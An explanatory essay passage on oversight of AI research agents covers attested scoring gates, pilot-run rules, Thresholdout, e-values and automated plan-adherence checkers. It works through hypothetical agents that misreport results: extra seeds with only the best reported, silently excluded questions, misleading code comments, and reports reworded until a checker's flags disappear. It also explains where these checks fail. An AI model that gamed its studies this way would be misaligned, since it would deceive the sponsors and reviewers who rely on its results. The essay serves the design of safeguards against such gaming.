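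This comparison works best for expensive experiments. Once the script has stored a model's activations, it can train another probe in seconds, which is too little time to notice on a bill. For such short runs, the count of requests at the scoring service is more useful. An agent might train a hundred unlogged probes, but it couldn't find out which does best on the test questions without sending their scores to the service. Neither check covers a second computer owned by the user, so the labels must not exist anywhere the user can reach.

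### Can hardware vouch for the record?

Readers still have to trust the operator, who controls the gate, the labels and the log. Hardware attestation can reduce this trust. Some processors contain a signing key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. When the machine loads a program into protected memory, the processor hashes the program and signs the hash. A reader who trusts the manufacturer can then check that a genuine processor loaded exactly this program. If the program also has the processor sign hashes of its data and output, the reader can connect the reported numbers to the committed script.

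An attested run could still be one of many, since the operator could run the same script on twenty machines and publish one result with a valid signature. It therefore makes more sense to attest the gate and the scoring service. If the labels are encrypted and only the attested service can get the key, the operator can't score a detector without going through the service. The service can also include a running count of its requests in every signed result.

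Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted the keys that attestation relies on from some processors, so the method is safest when the operator rents the hardware from a company with no interest in the result. Whoever wrote the labels may also have kept a copy, so for a high-stakes study the sponsor could commission the test questions from a separate group and have that group encrypt the labels before the operator receives them.

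## Should pilot runs be forbidden, separated or counted?

The sandbox described in the last section lets an agent debug its code on made-up rows, but releases no real data until the agent has frozen its plan. That comes close to a ban on pilot runs. A ban is the easiest rule to enforce, but many machine-learning experiments are hard to plan well without pilots. An operator can instead allow pilots on separate data, or allow them on the test data and count them.

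### Why an operator might ban pilots

A clinical trial clearly starts when a doctor assigns the first patient to a treatment. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) find it hard to identify such a starting point in natural language processing (NLP). It is even less clear for a research agent, because a pilot of the probe study and its confirmatory run can be the same script with a different seed, and the agent can call either one debugging.

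Pilots are also cheap for an agent to run. The economist John Horton and his co-workers think preregistration is pointless when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes them as saying the benefit is hard to see "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". They argue that preregistration works for ordinary experiments because high costs already discourage people from trying many versions. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that a rule has to discourage this when cost no longer does. Reanalysing published studies is nearly free too, and researchers who do it now widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews.

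If pilot runs are banned, the agent can't learn anything about the result without filing a plan, and every plan appears in the register. Without a ban, it could run fifty pilots and register only the hypotheses that had already worked.

Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, describe how this happens among human researchers. Someone who invents a statistical method tries it on a few datasets, adjusts it, and then publishes an evaluation on the same datasets. Of the 115 recent biostatistics articles they surveyed, 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same article, and only one stated its hypotheses explicitly. They consider nearly all such evaluations exploratory. *Position* (2024) makes the same criticism of empirical research in machine learning.

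### What a plan written blind gets wrong

The best argument against a ban comes from the same survey. Lange and colleagues say that researchers probably lack the information to plan a confirmatory study of a new method without earlier evidence about it. Medicine tests a drug in several smaller phases before the large confirmatory trial. Even with a detailed plan, researchers may face choices they didn't foresee. Some of these researchers had worked on a comparison of methods for predicting cancer survival, and fixed the datasets, variables and methods beforehand. They still had to make other choices along the way, and a follow-up study found that such choices could change the results considerably.

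In the probe study, a pilot could catch a bad learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. Without a pilot, the agent might guess a rate that suits the probe but is far too high for the text classifier. The classifier would barely learn, the probe would easily outperform it, and the agent would report a misleading success despite following its plan exactly.

A pilot also shows how much the results vary, which determines how many questions the study needs. In the earlier example, the choice of 2,000 questions added a standard deviation of 0.010 to the measured gain, and the seeds added 0.005. Together they give

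√(0.010² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.011

If the true gain is 0.03, the study will then support the claim about 81% of the time. An agent that had never measured this variation might have planned for 500 questions. The questions would then contribute 0.020, the observed gain would have to reach about 0.034 to be significant, and the study would detect a true gain of 0.03 only 42% of the time.

An agent that can't learn from pilot runs before it freezes its plan will learn the same things afterwards and file amendments. One of the two fictional philosophers debating in Søgaard and colleagues warns that preregistration loses its value if researchers update their plans too often.

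Some tuning can go into the plan. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning algorithm instead of the settings. The probe plan could say that the agent will try the same 12 learning rates for each detector on part of the training data and keep the best one for each. This deals with the learning rate, but the agent still wouldn't know how many questions it needs, or about a bug that appears only on real data.

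### Does computer science need an exemption?

In a 2021 AI Magazine column, Gundersen looks for reasons why AI research should do without registered reports. He rejects the excuse that the field is mostly theoretical, citing an earlier survey in which 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. He can't build a case against registered reports, but he would limit them to experiments that test a hypothesis because he sees no value in registering exploratory ones.

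His other reservations are practical. Reviewing the plan takes time, and a new idea may stop being new in the meantime. A registered report also needs two rounds of review, while most AI conferences have one deadline and one round. A conference with several rounds could accept the plan in one and the finished paper in another, but researchers who missed the last deadline would leave behind a published plan with no results. He concludes that registered reports may belong in journals. A sponsor that commissions a study from an agent can review the plan the same day and doesn't need a conference, so these reservations matter less in that case.

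Søgaard and colleagues give a fuller case against preregistration. Many NLP projects begin because researchers want to understand a model, not because they have a hypothesis. They cite a study that found that multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structure. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand that structure would matter more than, say, ancestry. The sceptical philosopher also fears that supervisors would steer students towards safe hypotheses if registered work were easier to publish. His opponent replies that exploratory work wouldn't have to be registered. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), the proposal they are debating, says the same.

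Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine or law. Elsewhere, they argue, other researchers can correct errors quickly because NLP experiments are easy to repeat. But those corrections depend on somebody repeating the experiments, which is less likely if agents write papers faster than people can read them.

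An agent should be free to explore as long as it labels the results as exploratory. Pilot runs need rules only if the agent will call a later result confirmatory.

### When does a pilot do harm?

Suppose the probe has no real advantage, and the agent runs a pilot on questions and seeds that it won't use again. Whatever the pilot shows, the confirmatory run uses new questions and new seeds, so

P(false positive | pilot result) ≤ 0.05

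This holds for every possible pilot result, so it also holds on average. The agent could run a hundred such pilots and the confirmatory test would still have a 5% error rate.

Now suppose the agent tries eight layers on the 2,000 test questions and registers the one with the largest gain. The confirmatory run will repeat much of the luck that made this layer look good, and the false-positive rate can approach the 34% calculated earlier for eight independent tries. As with a secret rehearsal, changing only the seeds helps little.

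Separate pilots can still make an agent look better at prediction than it is. Suppose half of its ideas have a true gain of 0.03 and half have none. If it registers them all, about 43% of its predictions succeed. If it first pilots each idea on a separate set of questions as large as the real study's, and registers only those that show a gain of at least 0.02, about 78% succeed. The individual findings are sound, and the false-positive rate for an idea with no true gain hasn't changed. But a sponsor that rewards correct predictions would be rewarding the agent for foresight when it had already seen pilot results. The operator can ask for a forecast before the first pilot and judge the agent's foresight by that.

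Søgaard and colleagues offer a similar example in which the Greek physician Hippocrates studies ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could use one soldier to generate hypotheses, register them and test them on the other nine. Suppose he suspects that the heart is the seat of compassion and the brain the seat of reason, but early observations favour only the second idea. He might register that one and never mention the first. The test on the other nine soldiers would still be fair, because separate data protect the error rate, but readers would not learn about the idea he dropped. Similarly, readers can see which hypotheses an AI agent dropped only if its pilots are recorded.

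### Pilots on other data

The simplest compromise is to keep pilots away from the test questions. The agent can find most bugs with made-up rows, but it needs real questions for tuning and for measuring variation. The operator might set aside 3,000 questions from a pool of 20,000 for pilots and keep the other 17,000 sealed, enough for eight separate tests of 2,000 questions each.

Public datasets are harder to divide. The sceptic in the NLP debate points out that few papers introduce new data, so requiring registration before data collection would allow only one clean study per dataset. His opponent thinks the pressure to collect new test data would be healthy. An operator with a large pool of sealed data avoids the problem for a while, but each confirmatory run uses up some of that data.

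The pilot and test questions also have to differ in substance. If twenty questions come from the same encyclopedia article, the operator should put all twenty on the same side of the split.

The sandbox can show the agent only the pilot figures it needs for planning, without revealing which detector performs better. To plan the number of questions, the agent needs the standard deviation of the gain but not its mean. To choose a learning rate, it needs to know how each detector's settings compare with that detector's best setting, but not how the two detectors compare.

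For the 5% guarantee to hold, the sandbox must log the rule that divided the pool and the questions and seeds that each pilot used, across every session on the project. A reader can then check that the confirmatory run used none of the same questions or seeds. The number of pilots doesn't affect the guarantee, though readers will want to know it for other reasons.

### A pilot budget with full disclosure

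In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers report how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts isn't necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have registered the one that produced the expected pattern. Lange and colleagues likewise want a study's protocol to state which preliminary analyses the researchers have already run. A dishonest researcher can lie in either document, but when an AI agent runs its pilots in a sandbox, the answers can be filled in from the sandbox's log.

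The operator can also limit the pilots, for example to 20 runs and 12 GPU-hours. A limit keeps the search small enough for a reviewer to read through, and gives the agent a reason to use its pilots to resolve real uncertainties. It provides no statistical guarantee by itself, because 20 pilots on the test questions still give the agent 20 looks at the answers.

Disclosure is most useful for spotting an unfair comparison. Suppose the agent uses 19 of its 20 pilots to tune the probe and one to tune the text classifier. If all the pilots used separate questions, the test correctly shows that this probe beats this classifier, but the comparison is unfair because the classifier was tuned only once. Lange and colleagues note that researchers who invent a method tend to prefer it and to know it better than its rivals. A log of how many tuning runs each detector received would reveal the imbalance.

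Vaccaro also allows studies to proceed in stages if the rules for moving between stages are set in advance. For example, the agent could commit before the pilot to adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and to switching to harder items if it exceeds 90%. The gate can then apply these rules automatically. The sandbox has to log the rule, when the agent committed to it, the pilot result and the rule's output. Pilots that crash or stop early also count towards the budget.

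### Correcting for every try

Sometimes there is only one test set and the agent has already used it. The operator can then apply the same correction as for surplus plans. With 20 logged tries, the threshold for each is

0.05/20 = 0.0025

This greatly reduces statistical power. In the probe study, the observed gain would have to reach about 0.031 to pass the test, and the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03 would fall from 81% to 45%. An agent that ran its pilots on other questions and tested once would keep the 81% chance.

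The correction also only works if the agent fixes all 20 tries in advance, or at least doesn't choose later ones by looking at earlier scores, and agents will often break this condition. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading scores can be when it is broken. They generated random labels and 10,000 variables of pure noise, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for the holdout. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation here. It then let up to 500 of them vote on each label. No classifier could truly do better than 50%, but with 500 variables this one scored over 63% on the holdout.

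The arithmetic explains why. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks, with an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. One such variable is almost useless. But 500 votes add up to an average lead of about 7.6 for the right label, against a random spread of about √500 ≈ 22, so the vote is right with probability

Φ(7.6/22.4) ≈ 0.63

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 63% on 10,000 examples is 26 standard deviations above chance. Correcting for all 10,001 uses of the holdout would require only about 4.4. Counting the tries doesn't help here, because the last one was built from the answers to all the others.

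The correction does work for an adaptive agent if the scoring service returns only "pass" or "fail" and the agent stops at the first pass. Every earlier result is then a "fail", so the agent learns nothing it could use to tailor the next try to chance patterns in the test data, and its 20 tries can be treated as if they had been fixed in advance. The sandbox must therefore log every try on the test data before it starts, and record exactly what the agent sees afterwards.

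### A holdout that survives reuse

Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to give more informative answers. In their procedure, called Thresholdout, the analyst has full access to the training data but can query the holdout only through a program. A query is any score between 0 and 1 averaged over examples, such as accuracy. Let t be its average on the training set and h its average on the holdout. The operator chooses a tolerance T and a budget B. For each query, the program takes these steps:

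1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. It compares the gap |h − t| with T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns t.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns h plus fresh noise, reduces the budget by one and redraws part of the noise in the tolerance.

Suppose T is 0.04 and a probe scores 0.80 on the training data. If it scores 0.79 on the holdout, the program will usually return 0.80, and the agent learns only that there is no large gap between the two scores. If it scores 0.72 because the agent has overfit to the training data, the program returns a figure near 0.72 and uses up one unit of the budget.

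In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier while using Thresholdout.

The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, n, but the number of large gaps has to grow more slowly than n². For m queries answered to within τ, with failure probability β, the proof needs a holdout of order

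n ≈ (ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

This formula leaves out large constants. For 20 queries with τ = 0.02, β = 0.05 and a budget of one, the full theorem requires about 28 million questions. A fresh holdout for each query would require about 8,400 questions, or 170,000 in total. The theorem requires fewer questions than fresh holdouts when the search is very long. For a million queries, it requires about 70 million, compared with 22 billion for fresh holdouts.

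In practice, Thresholdout needs far less data than the proof suggests. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 holdout examples and looser settings than the proof requires, and saw essentially no overfitting. An operator who does the same relies on experiments rather than a theorem. The probe study uses AUROC, which compares pairs of answers, so it would need an extension of Thresholdout that Dwork and colleagues mention but don't work out. Also, an estimate that can be off by 0.04 can't settle whether a gain reaches 0.02. Thresholdout is better suited to guiding a long automated search, with the final claim tested once on sealed questions.

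The sandbox must log every query, every answer and the remaining budget. All agents and sessions on the project must share one budget; otherwise an agent could get a full budget again by restarting the program. The noise must also stay hidden, because anyone who knows it can subtract it.

### Letting the evidence add up

The methods described so far penalize extra tries. With e-values, each new experiment can add to the evidence, and the agent can stop at any time.

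An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a payout of $20 or more has a probability of at most 1/20. If the agent stakes its whole payout on the next experiment each time, the e-values multiply:

E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

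If the null is true, the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many experiments the agent runs.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system on this principle and named it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. One agent designs an experiment that could refute the null hypothesis, and another writes the code, runs it and obtains a p-value. The software turns this into an e-value:

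e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published figures fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first experiment gave p = 1, so E fell to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised E to 2.67. The third failed to run. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised E to 30.78, past the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. The formula gives 30.78 only if the failed experiment also multiplied E by 0.5, as if its p-value had been 1.

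The guarantee depends on three conditions. If the main null hypothesis is true, every smaller null that the agent tests must also be true. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so POPPER's design agent sees only column names and descriptions for data it hasn't used. And the decision to stop may depend only on data already seen.

The table compares versions of POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research, and on a set of hypotheses about interleukin-2. Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling columns so that no real relationship remained, and the target rate was 10%. Power is the share of true hypotheses that the system confirmed, and it means little where the false positive rate is far above the target.

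| Version | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| No check that tests are relevant | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| With Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
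| With OpenAI's o1 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 65.4% | 33.6% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent and doesn't allow for optional stopping. The other failures show that e-values protect only against faults that the three conditions cover. Without a check on relevance, the agent rejects small nulls that have little to do with the main one. A weak model can produce invalid p-values, and multiplying them makes the error look more convincing. When Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's mistakes, misread p-values were the most common cause (36%), and in another 17% the test didn't follow from the hypothesis. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

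The second condition requires that the model's training had nothing to do with the data, but POPPER used public datasets that may have been discussed in a model's training text. On real data, the model could choose analyses that it learned in training give small p-values. Shuffling destroys any relationships the model learned, so the false-positive rates in the table don't measure this risk.

In the probe study, e-values let the agent safely repeat the experiment until it works, as long as each repeat uses new questions. At α = 0.05, the product of the e-values from all the runs has to reach 20. A single run would need p = 0.000625 to get there, much stricter than 0.05, but two runs at p = 0.0125 each would also reach it. A pilot can count towards the total if the agent fixes its test before seeing the data. An agent that expects to run only one experiment is better off with an ordinary p-value.

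The sandbox must log each hypothesis and test before it releases the data, and then log the p-value, including failures and values near 1. It must also record which data each experiment used and the reason for stopping. Leaving out disappointing experiments breaks the guarantee. In the ZAP70 example, dropping the first and third experiments would have raised the total from about 31 to about 123.

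## How can a program check that the executed code matches the plan?

A complete run log helps only if someone compares it with the plan, and doing this by hand is slow. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that its team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs of its agents' six-day projects. A program can do much of this work. If the plan is the analysis script itself, the program can compare its hash with that of the executed script, and if the plan is a structured file, it can compare the settings one by one. When the plan is ordinary prose, a language model has to judge whether the agent followed it.

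Suppose the plan for the probe study calls for 10 seeds and 2,000 test questions, with no exclusions, but the log shows 14 seeds and 1,930 questions. The agent ran the frozen script once per seed, on a copy of the test file that left out 70 questions with very long answers. Its report presents only 10 of the seeds and describes the test data only as "the held-out questions". The sealed gate described earlier would have prevented this by launching the script itself, but in this looser sandbox the agent launches its own runs.

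Either change could decide the result. In the earlier example, the average gain over ten seeds had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the standard deviation for a single seed is about 0.016. Reporting only the best 10 of 14 seeds would then raise the mean gain by about 0.007 on average. The exclusion could have an even larger effect. If half the answers are false and the agent drops the 70 false answers that a detector ranks lowest, the detector's AUROC could rise from 0.80 to as much as 0.86.

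| Check | Four extra seeds | 70 missing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the script | Missed | Missed |
| Hashes of the script and the test file | Missed | Flagged as a changed file, with no detail |
| Plan against the agent's settings file | Missed | Missed |
| Plan against the run log, setting by setting | Flagged: 14 instead of 10 | Flagged: 1,930 instead of 2,000 |
| Language model, plan against report | Missed | "Insufficient evidence" at best |
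| Language model, plan against code and log | Probably flagged | Probably flagged, perhaps with the reason |

### Comparing hashes

When the script is the plan, the program recomputes the script's hash and compares it with the committed one. This takes a fraction of a second and requires no judgement. But a hash covers only the file it was computed from, and in the example the agent didn't change the script. Hashing the test file as well reveals the filtered copy, but not what the agent removed. Neither hash reveals the extra seeds, because all 14 runs used the same script and the same test file.

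Settings can also change at run time. A script may default to 10 seeds but accept another number from the command line, or it may import a library that the agent has edited. The manifest should therefore also cover the data, libraries, settings and launch command, and the operator should start each run from a clean copy of everything in it.

A matching hash doesn't mean the script does what its author intended. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes an indexing error in a trusted, human-written helper program. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) gives examples from statistical time-series analyses, such as code that assumed 365 trading days a year when there are about 252. A frozen script with either error would pass the hash check every time.

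### Comparing settings

A structured plan has a named field for each setting, such as `seeds: 10` and `test_questions: 2000`. The program compares these fields with the run log and lists the differences. It has to use the values that the run actually used. The agent's settings file in the example still lists 10 seeds and 2,000 questions, so comparing the plan with that file would show no differences. The sandbox should record each setting after all overrides and count the questions that reached the scoring code.

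The plan should include a hash of the list of question numbers, because an agent that replaced the 70 questions with 70 easier ones would still have 2,000 and would pass a check of the count. The plan should also give the seeds, or the rule that generates them, so that the program can identify which seeds the agent added and which it left out.

With this information, a program can recalculate the claim. Say the 10 reported seeds have a mean gain of 0.022, which is above the threshold of 0.02. Six of them were in the plan and four were replacements, and both groups average 0.022. The four planned seeds that the agent left out average −0.002. The mean over the ten planned seeds is

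(6 × 0.022 + 4 × (−0.002)) / 10 = 0.0124

so the claim fails. (This still uses the 1,930 questions. Restoring the other 70 requires new scores.)

To automate this step, the decision rule has to be machine-readable too. The psychologists Daniël Lakens and Lisa DeBruine proposed writing hypothesis tests this way in 2021. For the probe study, the file could define three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the mean gain is at least 0.02 and the p-value is below 0.05.
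- **Contradicted:** the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the gain is below 0.02.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

A program that compares the plan and the log field by field misses anything not recorded in a field. It can also miss cases where the same value means different things in the plan and the code. If both the plan and the log say layer 20, the program reports a match, even if the plan counts layers from one and the code counts from zero and therefore reads the twenty-first layer.

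It also flags trivial differences, such as a sample that is larger than planned by one, but the documentation for metacheck, Scienceverse's program for checking papers, advises researchers to discuss even these.

### What a checkable plan has to specify

Vaccaro's preregistration template is for experiments on AI agents, but most of its fields suit any study that calls a language model. The table combines the template with Vaccaro's list of choices that researchers can exploit, and adds the record a program would need to check each item.

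| Item | Too vague | Checkable | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "GPT-4" | An exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, or the hash of downloaded weights | Model name in each request, or hash of the loaded file |
| Prompts | A summary | Full text, including system messages and examples | Text of each request |
| Sampling | "Default settings" | Temperature, other sampling settings, seed and token limit | Settings in each request |
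| Retries | "Retry if necessary" | Which errors allow a retry, and how many times | Number of requests per item |
| Parsing | "Extract the answer" | The parsing code and its treatment of malformed answers | Raw outputs and hash of the parser |
| Exclusions | "Remove unusable items" | A rule that a program can apply | Numbers of the removed items |
| Stopping | "Until results are stable" | A fixed number of runs, or an exact stopping rule | Every run launched |

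Some of these can change a result considerably, even though they look like routine details. Suppose a model answers yes to 60 questions, answers no to 30 and refuses 10. The share of yes answers is 67% if the agent excludes the refusals and 60% if it counts them as no. Vaccaro names four options for refusals: exclude them, fill in a value, retry or give them their own category. An agent that decides afterwards can pick the option that helps its claim.

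If another language model grades the answers, the plan also has to include that model's version and prompt. When a study repeats a test across several models or prompts, Vaccaro wants the plan to list every variant and the paper to report every result. A program can check this by comparing the planned variants with the reported results.

A provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, in which case the name in the log will still match the plan. Vaccaro recommends recording the access date and archiving all inputs and outputs. A program can then use the archive to check how the agent parsed and counted the model's answers, although it can't restore the old model.

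### When the plan is prose

Most existing preregistrations are written for people, and a program can't reliably turn a sentence like "we will exclude unclear items" into a structured field. A language model can at least compare the meaning of two passages.

RegCheck, a free tool from researchers at the universities of Bern and Oxford, does this for registrations and published papers. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, explain that people rarely make the comparison themselves. In one survey they cite, only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at information in a trial registry in the past two years. The tool works in four steps:

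1. It extracts the text of both documents and removes the references.
2. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size, exclusion criteria or primary outcome.
3. For each topic, a search program finds the most relevant passages in both documents. It converts passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picks those closest to the topic's definition, and adds some that contain important keywords.
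4. A language model reads these passages and returns "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence", with references to the exact quotations.

Each topic gets a separate call to the model, so a mistake about the hypotheses can't influence the verdict on the statistics.

Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck with an invented diabetes trial and eleven topics. The tool finds no deviation on five topics and insufficient evidence on three, and it flags the other three. The researchers had tightened the threshold for excluding patients with poor kidney function from 30 to 45 mL/min. They had also replaced the primary outcome, the change in a measure of blood sugar, with the share of patients who reached a target level, without disclosing the switch. Finally, they had enrolled 212 patients instead of 300 and explained in the paper that recruitment was slow. All three get the same label,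 although the undisclosed change of outcome is much more worrying than the disclosed shortfall in enrolment.

For the probe study, RegCheck would compare the plan with the agent's report, find 10 seeds in both, and probably return "no deviation". The report doesn't give the number of questions, so the best verdict on that point is "insufficient evidence". Cummins and colleagues are working on a comparison of planned analyses with analysis code, but the July 2026 version doesn't include one.

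RegCheck has no published validation figures yet. Cummins and colleagues say it seems generally very accurate, and it has caught deviations that members of their team missed. But they call this testing anecdotal and advise users to verify all output. They plan to measure whether RegCheck agrees with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with one another, and to test it on artificial documents with known inconsistencies.

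They leave the final decision to a person because the tool can raise false alarms and miss real deviations, experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, and some deviations are justified. In uniAKTUELL's *Transparency in clinical trials*, Cummins adds that an AI system can't take responsibility for its mistakes. That last reason also applies to a sponsor, because anyone who loses a payment or a publication over a false alarm needs a person to appeal to.

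An operator who can choose the checker's model and prompt after the study might find a combination that passes the study. Cummins and colleagues cite an experiment in which a colon in the required output format changed a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The frozen plan should therefore include the checker's version and prompt. A research agent may use a tool like RegCheck to find its own undisclosed changes, as Cummins and colleagues suggest for human authors. But an agent with unlimited access could also reword its report until the flags disappeared, so the official check has to include the run log.

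#### A judge for plan adherence

RegCheck reads documents, but a language model can also read the record of an agent's actions. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of language-model judges for this in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, short for "goal, plan, action". One judges plan adherence, or whether the agent's actions correspond to each step of its plan. Others judge qualities such as how good the plan is and how the agent uses tools.

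The judges were tested on 59 records of a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web, in which human experts had marked 281 errors. Together the judges found 267 of them (95%), while a single judge with one general prompt found at most 154 (55%). Splitting the work into narrow questions evidently helps, and RegCheck splits its work for the same purpose.

The judges agreed with human assessments 73.1% of the time on average. When the same judges scored the same records repeatedly, their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. These figures describe the set of judges as a whole, so the plan-adherence judge may do better or worse.

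This judge would also need a change before it could enforce a frozen plan, because it accepts steps that the agent has replanned. That is sensible for a web search, but it means an agent could see a disappointing gain, write a new plan, follow it carefully and get full marks. The operator has to give the judge the committed plan and tell it to ignore later versions unless the agent filed them as amendments. The judge also needs an explicit plan, so Jia and colleagues left it out of their tests on a coding agent and a commercial data agent, whose records contained none.

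### Reading the code and running it

A language model can find mismatches that nobody thought to make a field for. The AI reviewers in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* caught code that silently dropped observations, and parameters whose values differed between the text and the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals repeatedly praised the reviews for checking the code. One AI reviewer noticed that a program might not detect a type of genetic data the way the paper described.

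Access to code also makes reviews harsher. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared two kinds of AI review for papers by three research agents. Reviews that considered the code and other files gave lower scores, by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Luo and colleagues' auditor caught far more selective reporting when it had the logs and code.

An author's description of code can mislead a checker that reads it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that about 75% of AI code reviewers' activity was reading and searching, and only 8% was running code. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A research agent's script might contain the comment "uses all ten preregistered seeds" above a line that selects the best ten.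 The operator can remove comments before the check and withhold the agent's summary of its work.

AI reviewers can also miss omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information. A program that has a structured plan can catch such gaps by requiring a result for every entry in the plan.

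The best evidence for running the code comes from a study of AI agents on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. Over 12 weeks from August to November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data attached. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. One laboratory also set up a journal with AI authors, editors and reviewers. Times Higher Education reports that running the code and data there caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

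Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says that testing reviewers' important objections by rerunning code and checking data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It is unclear from the report whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', but in either case reading alone had often led to the wrong answer.

In the same study, two AI judges gave 202 of the agents' papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for similar papers by people, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). A high score for rigour is therefore a poor substitute for a rerun. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it covers only computational research.

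Rerunning the agent's code can expose invented numbers and broken programs, but it won't necessarily expose a departure from the plan. If someone reruns the probe script with the agent's ten chosen seeds and 1,930 questions, the result will be 0.022 again. To detect a departure, the operator has to run the committed script on the committed data, with all 2,000 questions and the ten planned seeds. That rerun gives the gain that the plan would have produced, whatever the agent did. In the earlier example it would take about 40 GPU-hours, as much as the original study. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the plan should state how large a difference is acceptable.

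### How many flags are true?

Most of the flags raised by Luo and colleagues' auditor would be false if flaws were rare, and a much more accurate checker can have the same problem. Let b be the share of runs that deviate, s the chance that the checker flags a deviating run, and f the chance that it flags a faithful one. The share of flags that are true is

P(deviation | flag) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

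Suppose 5% of runs deviate from the plan, and the checker correctly classifies 90% of deviating runs and 90% of faithful ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 deviate and the checker flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 faithful runs, so only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are correct. An operator who penalised every flagged agent would penalise about two faithful agents for each one that deviated. A clean result is much more reliable in this example, since only 5 of the 860 runs that pass have a deviation.

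The same checker's results mean something different when deviations are common. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 92 preregistered studies, of which only 15 fully followed their plans. At that 84% deviation rate, 98% of the checker's flags would be correct, but 36% of the studies it passed would have a deviation. Some of the agents described earlier departed from loosely worded plans in most of their runs, so an operator can't assume that the deviation rate is near 5%.

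Real checkers also vary far more than this example suggests. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* tested eight language models as code reviewers on 47 planted defects and 69 sound pieces of code. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound pieces. If 5% of runs deviate, only about one in twelve flags from a model that wrongly rejects 40 of 69 sound pieces would be correct, even if it caught every deviation. A model that wrongly rejected none of the 69 could still plausibly have a false-rejection rate as high as 4%, and at that rate only a little over half of its flags would be correct.

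False alarms could block sound code in that system, because each piece of code gets only five submissions. If a reviewer wrongly rejects sound code 58% of the time and each decision is independent, the code will fail all five about 7% of the time. It will fail more often if the reviewer repeats the same mistaken objection.

A second checker can help, depending on how the operator combines the two checkers' results. The table shows a hypothetical case with 10,000 runs, 500 of which deviate from the plan, and two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time.

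| Rule for raising a flag | Deviations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Either of two checkers | 495 | 1,805 | 22% |
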